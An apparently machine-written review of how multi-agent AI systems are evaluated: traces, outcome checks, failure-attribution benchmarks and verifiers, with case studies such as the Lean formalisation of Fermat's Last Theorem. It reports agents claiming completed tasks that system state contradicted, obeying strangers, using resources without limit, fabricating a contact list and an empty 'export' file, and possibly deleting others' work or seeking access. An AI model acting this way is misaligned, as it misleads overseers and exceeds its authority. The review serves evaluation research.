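Companies that run agents for customers rarely have a correct answer to grade each run against. Their engineers learn about faults from complaints, logs and watching agents work. This evidence comes from real tasks or open-ended trials, but the people who publish it choose which cases to show and seldom say how many runs they examined.

### How Anthropic's research system divides a search

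Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the multi-agent system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once and gives each a part of the question. Each sub-agent searches the web, judges the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Finally, a citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

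In this version, the lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a batch to finish before it continues. While it waits, it can't redirect a sub-agent that is off track, and one slow search delays the whole team.

The reported gain of 90.2% compares Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents with Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the task among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind the percentage, so the gain could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

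In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. If these averages held in the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the agent it beat. Anthropic warns in *Building multi-agent systems* that developers often use teams where a single agent would perform better.

### What the engineers saw, and what they graded

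Anthropic's engineers found many of the early faults by running simulations with the system's own prompts and tools and watching the agents step by step. Some lead agents started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and some distracted one another with updates.

Vague instructions also led sub-agents to duplicate work. When a lead told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A grader might have noticed a gap in the finished report, but not the duplicated work. The engineers changed the lead's prompt so that it gave each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules for team size, ranging from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple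 fact to more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

Once the system was in use, customers complained that agents missed obvious information. The engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded full traces. The engineers also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, without reading the conversations, to protect privacy. These patterns can show that a lead agent starts too many sub-agents, but they could not show that the researcher on the bus report failed to mention in its summary that the grant had closed.

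Anthropic addresses such losses by letting sub-agents save their work as files and send the lead agent only a reference. The writer of the bus report could then have opened the researcher's notes, but would not have been required to.

Although Anthropic monitors its agents in this way, it still advises grading the end state when agents change files or databases over many turns. For complex workflows, it suggests checking at several points whether a specific change has happened, rather than judging every step. For research reports, its LLM judge scores factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools, of which only the last is purely about the process.

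The engineers used traces to find faults and outcome scores to check whether a change had helped.

Some faults could be found without a trace. Human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms, which publish pages designed to rank high in search engines, to academic papers and personal blogs. Automated tests had missed this, but a careful reader could find it by checking the citations in the finished reports. Anthropic doesn't report how much each repair improved the results, so readers can't tell from its account how much harm the duplicated searches did.

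### Reports that the system's state contradicted

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, files, a command line and access to Discord, a chat service. In several of the paper's eleven cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report.

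An outcome evaluator would catch this by checking the system instead of believing the agent, just as it would check the database for a flight reservation. Some agents also followed instructions from people who were not their owners, which is harder to catch. Deleting a file may be right if the owner asked for it and a serious breach if a stranger did, but the file is gone either way. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the trace, which shows who gave the instruction.

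The researchers also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and saw agents use computing resources without limit. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose representative cases, the eleven cases don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such faults.

A longer public experiment, the AI Village, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a shared group chat and shared files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how four of these agents organised an event in 2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed.

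The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent lost more than eight hours, and together they lost over 32, before a person ended the search.

A check of the result would have found an empty file and no list, but not the reason four agents kept looking. The record of who created the file, and on what evidence, explains their search, and Reid and colleagues suggest attaching this information to shared files. They also suggest combining models from different companies, but this team already did, and the false belief still spread.

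### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Teams of Claude agents formalised this one twice in 2026.

| | First run (August) | Second run (reported in November) |
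|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | A shared database and Git, a tool for combining changes to code |
| Starting material | Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, and 106 files adapted from two other projects | 59 intermediate statements to prove, definitions, an outline and 47 lemmas from earlier work |

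The second run was about nine times as fast, but this is weak evidence for the value of adding agents because the model was newer and the team started with material from earlier work.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the second run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One lead agent directed 999 helpers, each with its own virtual machine. Anthropic did not tell the agents how to work together. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then divided the 60 statements, including the final theorem, among groups of 16 or 17 agents.

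After 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers increasingly created and took on subtasks without waiting for the lead.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. About 750 helpers worked on it, splitting it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They completed it after 28.4 hours, and the whole proof passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

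Ten levels of handovers are less worrying here than they would be on the bus report, where every handover can lose a constraint. Each subtask is a precise statement in Lean, so if a helper proves something slightly different, the larger proof won't compile. A helper can still choose a useless statement.

### Checking the proof

Even with Lean, the team behind the first run had to define success carefully. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that Prove2Me marked a theorem as proved after checking its proof separately, assuming the theorems it relied on. If one agent proved A by assuming B and another proved B by assuming A, both proofs would pass these checks, but the circular reasoning would leave both theorems unproved.

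The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one project. The build would have failed if the result had rested on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written checker accepted every part.

After these checks, no fault in the teamwork can make the theorem false, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether the theorem holds doesn't need the trace. This is about as complete as an outcome test gets.

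The trace still contains coordination failures. Agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a lemma that was false as written, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma, and the reviewer that had approved that lemma found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

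These false acceptances are good evidence for the stronger claim, since nothing in the finished theorem shows that they occurred. But they could only have wasted effort, because Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement. In the first case, the second agent caught the error before anyone tried to write a proof that relied on the lemma.

An earlier failure was more serious. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of the statements that agents have proved and those still open. Lean would have shown that the early attempts had produced no complete proof, but not that the agents lacked a shared record.

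### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean's verdict doesn't include the cost of a run. Mediasat gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the first run's six billion tokens would cost $240,000 and the second run's two billion about $80,000, excluding input. An evaluator can calculate these figures from a token count, but needs the trace to find out how much was spent on duplicated or abandoned work.

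The first proof is also hard to maintain. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. Claude attributed the duplication to agents proving each theorem in isolation.

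Lean doesn't check for this coordination failure, but a program that counts duplicates can detect it in the finished files without an execution trace. Whether the duplication matters depends on the user. It doesn't affect the truth of the theorem, but it would count against adding the proof to Mathlib, whose maintainers want general results that other people can read and reuse. The second proof is about a seventh as long, which suggests less repetition but doesn't establish it.

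In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a mathematician who had been formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem notes that the agents followed a 1995 exposition instead. A process score based on agreement with the modern plan would also have penalised this valid route.

The trace can add most to an evaluation by showing how agents behaved. A thousand agents with their own machines and the right to change a shared project could delete one another's work or look for access they should not have, and might still produce a correct proof. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, list "layered safety controls" as part of the second run's design, alongside general tools and the shared database. Checking the proof in Lean does not show whether those controls worked. OpenAI's published cases of agent misconduct in 2026 also concern conduct rather than task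 scores. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that hundreds of agents divided the work in a fairly sophisticated way in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The logs also show how agents report their progress. When a person on the first run's team asked whether the whole theorem was formalised, a Claude agent decided that it had to say what nobody had checked yet. It reported that the theorem was proved on the platform, pending an independent recheck. Exaggerating would not have changed the proof, but it could have led the company to announce the result too early. However, Claude selected most of the published excerpts, so they are weak evidence of how the agents usually behaved.

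Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean. Mediasat describes a prototype operating system that more than 1,000 sub-agents built in eight days. It starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface and a login screen. An evaluator can test each of these features, but a login screen that passes its test may still let an intruder in. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave several swarms of agents 12 hours each to build an open-world fantasy game, and found coordination much more difficult when agents depend on one another's work. A game has no reference answer, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as success before scoring it.

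### Why testing the whole system is costly

In an August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments where agents meet unknown agents with no common authority. They argue that an organisation should test the complete system, because agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together. These failures often take several rounds of interaction to develop, so a test with single questions and answers will usually miss them.

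The testers assemble all the agents in a closed environment that resembles the real one, starting with few agents and a limited range of actions. They then introduce faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a delayed reply or a corrupted handover, and measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The finished report can show whether the team recovered, but the testers need the trace to learn which agent made the repair, as with the error planted in the bus team's notes.

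Testing multi-agent systems is expensive partly because each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations. If each agent can be working normally, missing a message or relying on a false one, a team of four has 3⁴ = 81 combinations and a team of ten has 59,049. The same starting point can also lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run. They need about 196 runs of each version to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. If every run used as many output tokens as the second Fermat proof, testing each version would cost almost $16 million at list prices. Agents and their connections may also change after the test, which makes the results less relevant to the system in use.

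When a system includes agents from different companies, each company keeps its own logs, and a supplier may not let a customer inspect its agents' instructions. Nobody can follow an error from one company's agent to another's unless the companies agree to share records or build a joint test.

Evidence from real use could make up for some of this, but Reid and colleagues find it scarce. Public databases mainly record harms that have already made the news, and companies have reason not to disclose smaller failures they discover themselves. Anthropic's accounts have a related weakness, because the company built the systems, ran them and decided what to publish. These accounts show that certain faults occur, but not how often.

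A company could estimate how often its successful runs contain serious coordination failures by reviewing a random sample of those runs. If the reviewers found no such failures in 300 runs, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its successful runs contained one. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise every such failure in a trace.

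## How reliable process analysis is

A person or a model reading a trace can overlook a serious fault or blame a harmless one. Researchers have tested this mainly through failure attribution, comparing a model's answers with labels from human experts. They have also had models judge a team's work during the run and measured whether final scores improved.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for with a thought experiment. Take a failed run and replace one agent's faulty action with a correct one. If the run would then have succeeded, the faulty action was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one:

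step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the decisive step, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent. The table applies this test to the first six steps of the original bus report.

| Step | What happened | Would a correct action have saved the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lead asked for prices, running costs and grants | There was no fault to correct |
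| 2 | The researcher found that the grant had closed and noted it | There was no fault to correct |
| 3 | The researcher left the closure out of its summary | Yes, if the lead passed the information on |
| 4 | The lead sent the writer the summary without the notes | Yes, if the writer read the notes |
| 5 | The writer subtracted the grant from the cost | Yes, if the writer looked up the grant |
| 6 | The checker compared the draft with the summary and approved it | Yes, if the checker read the notes and the lead had the draft corrected |

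By this definition, step 3 is decisive and the researcher is responsible. But steps 4 to 6 pass the same test, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that evaluators choose the earliest only by convention. Both answers also depend on the definition's assumption that later agents would respond properly to the correction. Nobody has rerun the team to check, and a real writer might ignore the notes. A model that only reads the log can't settle this, because it approximates the test by reasoning about what would have happened (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026).

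*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a verifier was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the paper blames the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until then. In the bus report, that would be the checker at step 6, so a model that answered "the researcher, step 3" would be right only under the first definition.

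### 184 failures with a labelled culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a data set called Who&When. The agents were answering questions from two similar benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their traces have at most ten steps. The other traces come from Magentic-One, which engineers designed, and have up to 130 steps.

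Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model find the cause of a failure. The table averages GPT-4o's results over the short and long traces, each with and without the correct answer to the original question.

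| Method | How the model reads the trace | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | It reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | It reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | It chooses the half that contains the mistake, then repeats this within that half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
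| Random guess | – | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method achieved both of the paper's best results, which were 53.5% accuracy at identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% at identifying the step where the mistake occurred. Reading the whole trace at once helped the model compare agents, while reading it step by step helped locate the mistake. The best step accuracy was slightly above chance, and on short traces, reading the whole trace at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step.

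The predictions were more useful in aggregate. For Magentic-One, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did, so an engineer would have known which agent to improve first. But this agreement is weak evidence that the model could diagnose individual failures, because attributing every failure to the web-browsing agent would have led to the same decision.

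### Fuller traces

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the bus trace contained only outputs, a reader would see the writer's faulty draft but not know whether the writer had received the researcher's notes. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such records.

Researchers built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the agents' inputs, their configuration and the system's design. Of these runs, 176 come from two multi-agent systems and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. In the main experiment, a model could search the trace for information. The researchers then removed parts of the record.

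| What the model could see | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The complete record therefore raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, and most of the loss came from missing inputs. An engineer can get this gain just by changing what the harness saves. Letting the model rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy further, to 33.3%, but hardly changed agent accuracy.

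Early mistakes were still hard to find. In Magentic-One traces, the model located 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, when a search fails or two pieces of evidence conflict.

### Better methods and longer runs

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher step accuracy on Who&When with a two-stage method. A model first lists suspicious steps and graphs the dependencies between steps. It then estimates how much closer to the correct answer the run would have come if certain steps had been right, and picks the step whose correction helps most. Averaged over six models, the method found 44.8% of the decisive steps in the short traces and 20.7% in the long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

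With GPT-5, the simple all-at-once method found 15.9% of the steps in the short traces and 3.5% in the long ones, compared with 47.6% and 24.1% for DCFA, so a newer model alone was evidently not enough. A small change to the prompt can also make a large difference. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and reminded GPT-4o of the annotators' instructions, which raised its accuracy on the long traces from 6% to 24%. That is about as accurate as GPT-5 with DCFA, although the two experiments were not identical.

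DCFA also has practical limits. It uses the correct answer to the original question, which a company running live agents seldom has. Its second stage raised accuracy on the whole data set from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the running time from 32 seconds to 300. Wang and colleagues recommend using the method to assist human analysis rather than replace it.

Failures in long tasks are even harder to trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In one of them, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel total. The best of five existing methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 13.2% of the runs, and a new method found it in 24.1%. On a subset of 200 runs, the new method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and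 31.5% with Kimi K3.

The new method named the responsible agent in 51.1% of the 1,140 runs. Always naming the role most often responsible in each of the five sources would have been correct in 40.3%, so much of the method's accuracy may come from favoring the roles that usually fail.

People find the task hard too. When two annotators independently labelled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they agreed on the exact step in 40.3% of cases and on the agent in 66.1%. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. An accuracy of 24 to 32% looks less poor by comparison. But the final labels should be more reliable than a single annotator's, because experts reviewed the disagreements and excluded 60 runs that remained ambiguous or lacked enough support.

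### High scores without checking the run

Some models score very well at failure attribution for the wrong reasons. Researchers often make test cases by inserting an error into a run, so that they know where it is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that the insertion can itself reveal the error's location. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that ignored what the reasoning said and picked the last step that had any was right 99.7% of the time.

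GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of these errors, while models trained on the benchmark's labels found at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most nine. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which would not help an engineer debug a real run.

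Inserted errors can also be easier to spot from their wording. On another benchmark, a simple program that looked only at the wording of one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall because the benchmark contained about twice as many inserted errors as natural ones. The results for natural errors are a better basis than the overall scores for choosing between them to detect real failures.

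### Several repairs for the same failure

Better models and cleaner benchmarks may not solve the problem if a failed run has no single culprit. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same run. They also reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, responsibility was shared between agents, and in seven there was no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

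In one example of shared responsibility, the lead agent told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The web-browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Either agent could have prevented the wasted step, so attributing the coordination failure to only one would leave out the other's mistake.

The uncertain labels affect measured accuracy. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the cases that Ma and colleagues considered clear and in 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o found it in 44% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are rough because there are only 29 cases, but an average over both groups mixes model errors with doubtful labels.

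In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For instance, one expert might object that an agent wrote code before searching the web, while another might consider either approach reasonable.

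In and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this ranking with a model's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for the teams designed by engineers and 0.79 for those assembled by an algorithm, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier scores were low mainly because the evaluations allowed only one correct answer.

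In their rankings, models identify many of the steps that experts object to, so a short list of likely errors can be useful even when the first choice is often wrong. But a step that only one expert marked may be that expert's mistake. Agreement with the experts also does not show that correcting a step would have made the run succeed.

Explaining a failure is also different from preventing the next one. Correcting step 3 of the bus report would repair that report. If the engineer changed the lead's instructions so that it always forwarded the notes, the writer could catch similar omissions in later reports. The second change may be better even though it concerns a later step.

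### Editing a run and replaying it

*DoVer* tests a diagnosis by acting on it. The method works in four stages:

1. A model divides the failed run into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carried it out.
2. For each attempt, the model suggests which agent and step went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, either to the lead's plan or to an instruction for a sub-agent.
4. The system restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue from there.

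For the bus report, the correction might be a message telling the writer to consult the researcher's notes. Ma and colleagues ran each edited attempt three times.

| Source of the failed runs | Edited attempts | Success after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% |
| School mathematics, with a different team | 198 | 49.0% |

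Ma and colleagues summarise the first three rows by saying that the edits turned 18 to 28% of failed trials into successes. A trial is one edited attempt, and most failed runs contain several trials, so the share of runs that at least one edit repaired could be different.

The replays also tested the suspected causes. For the harder GAIA tasks, they fully supported 16.2% of these causes, partly supported 5.1%, and refuted 21.2%. One refuted cause was that the web agent had failed to find a file, when it had already opened that file. Results for the other 57.6% were inconclusive, usually because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the web agent could not jump to the end of a page. After the researchers gave it a scrolling tool and improved its handling of PDF files, edits repaired three previously inconclusive runs.

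Replay is stronger evidence than a label, since it shows whether the edited run succeeds. But a success doesn't prove the diagnosis, because the edit may give the team a better plan that helps even if the original step wasn't at fault. The team might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit. Ma and colleagues count a suggestion as fully supported if at least two of three replays succeed. If an unedited restart succeeded 20% of the time, about 10% of suggestions would meet that standard by chance, not far below the 16.2% for the harder GAIA tasks.

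An evaluator can measure how often restarting alone repairs a run by restarting the same runs from the same steps without an edit. Ma and colleagues compared *DoVer* with two methods that revise the work after the final answer. Those two methods repaired none of 26 failed runs, but they did not restart runs in the middle, so the comparison does not provide this control.

Replay requires a harness that can save and restore the full state of a run, and it can be unsafe or impossible if an agent has already sent an email or placed an order. It also repairs some runs in which nobody would agree on which agent caused the failure. In the bus report, an engineer could replay corrections at steps 3, 4 and 6 and choose the one that works most reliably, without first deciding which agent was at fault.

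### Judging a team while it works

Process judgments can also steer a run before it fails. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a verifier to six multi-agent systems. At each checkpoint, the system produced three candidate continuations, and the verifier chose the one it judged best. The checkpoints came after every agent's output in some experiments and after a complete round of the team's work in others.

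The researchers compared three kinds of verifier. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, assessed the candidates in words. A reward model gave each candidate the type of score normally used for finished answers. A process reward model, which was trained on mathematics solutions written by single models, scored intermediate steps. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and a set of GAIA questions that require web searches. The table gives some of the average scores, in per cent.

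| Team and test | When the verifier chose | No verifier | LLM judge | Reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, AIME 2024 | After each agent | 74.1 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| Debate, AIME 2024 | After each round | 74.1 | 72.7 | 81.1 | 70.3 |
| Debate, GAIA | After each round | 31.1 | 32.7 | 20.6 | 23.2 |
| AFlow, GAIA | After each agent | 11.5 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| DyLAN, GAIA | After each round | 19.4 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 9.7 |

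The verifier's type alone was not enough to predict whether it would raise or lower a team's score. When the verifiers chose after each agent's output, the judge raised the debating team's score on AIME 2024 by seven points, and the process reward model lowered it by six. When they chose after each round, the reward model helped but the judge no longer did. On GAIA, the process reward model halved DyLAN's score.

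The LLM judge nevertheless helped more often than it hurt. Across all 36 combinations of system, test and timing, the average score rose in 29 with the judge, 22 with the reward model and 16 with the process reward model. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the debating team's seven-point gain is about two problems. The verifier also made the team generate three times as many candidates. A fairer test would compare it with running the whole team three times without a verifier and taking the most common answer.

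Venkataramani and colleagues also found that the judge mostly made results steadier on mathematics problems that a team could already solve in some runs. It seldom enabled a team to consistently solve a problem that all three ordinary runs had failed. A verifier that only selects among candidates can't do much when none of them is heading toward a correct solution.

### Why finished traces are easier to diagnose

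The value of unfinished work depends partly on what happens next. Suppose a verifier must choose between two summaries for the bus report. One is short and clear but omits that the grant has closed, while the other is long and mentions it near the end. Without the researcher's notes, the verifier may choose the shorter one. Even with the notes, it has to predict whether the writer would look up the grant anyway. After the run, no prediction is needed because the trace contains the draft.

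Knowing the final result also helps. Given the correct answer, GPT-4o using the step-by-step method found 25.5% of the decisive steps in the short Who&When traces, compared with 15.3% without it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, knowing the result raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. A verifier choosing between candidates in the middle of a run doesn't have the result. Knowing it can also bias a reader, as with the labels of premature consensus in failed debates, so an evaluator who wants unbiased rates should hide the result from readers.

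A verifier's mistakes also have different consequences from an engineer's. If a verifier chooses the wrong candidate, the team continues from that candidate and may give a worse answer. If an engineer misreads a finished trace, the run is unchanged and the engineer can still test the diagnosis on a replay. The poor results in *MAS-ProVe* are therefore a good reason not to let an untested verifier direct a team, but they provide little evidence about whether traces can help an engineer find faults afterwards.

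### What a program can check

A program can establish many facts about a run without judgment, using only the trace, if the harness keeps a complete log that the agents cannot alter. The table compares these facts with others that a person or a model has to judge.

| Process fact | How to establish it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sent another a message | Message log | The recipient may have ignored the message |
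| An agent had certain information when it acted | Recorded input | Many traces contain only outputs |
| An agent read or changed a file | Tool and file logs | Access through the command line may be missing |
| An agent used a permission | Access log | A permitted action can still be wrong |
| A known name or figure survived a handover | Text search | The search counts a paraphrase as lost |
| A summary left out something important | Comparison with the source by a person or an LLM judge | Readers may disagree about what is important |
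| A check was thorough enough | Reading the check and the work | Knowing the result can bias the reader |
| A fault caused the failure | Judgment, followed by replays with and without a correction | Several corrections may work, or none on its own |

The first five rows describe events, and the last three describe their meaning or effect. A log can show that the checker never opened the notes, but not that this made the report wrong. A logged file access may also have served no purpose, especially if developers have rewarded agents for opening files.

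*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. It represents a failed run as a graph, in which a program fills in the order of events and links each error to the event where it occurred, while a language model proposes which errors caused others. The graph also separates harmless oddities, such as a repeated search, from errors that contributed to the failure. The program can reject a graph in which an error has no event attached, but it can't verify whether a proposed cause is real. The same limit applies in *LongRCA Bench*, where a program confirms that the evidence a model cites exists in the trace, but not that the diagnosis is right.

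Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. To build a test set, Yang and colleagues had two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, revise each graph until neither objected. The resulting graphs for 100 runs had a similarity score of 71.5 against graphs by human experts. The researchers call this strong agreement, and it may be good enough for comparing methods, but it leaves considerable room for error in any individual diagnosis. MAST's automatic annotator also agreed well with people overall, but individual labels can still be wrong.

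Strict rules for labeling causes leave many failures unexplained. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), 1,920 of 2,225 cause labels came from logged errors, evaluators' records or fixed rules, and a small language model supplied the other 305. These labels covered only 56.5% of the failures. Coverage rose to 90.8% when the model proposed labels for the remaining failures, but those labels relied on its judgment alone.

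Errors by a judge matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 successful runs, 50 of which contain a serious coordination failure. An LLM judge detects 80% of these failures and wrongly flags 10% of the sound runs. It flags 40 runs correctly and 95 incorrectly, so 70% of its flags are false and the apparent failure rate is 13.5% instead of 5%. If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the total:

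true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%. But the correction is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the company used 12% instead of 10%, it would calculate 2.2%, less than half the true rate. The company therefore needs people to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs from its own system, preferably without knowing what the judge decided.
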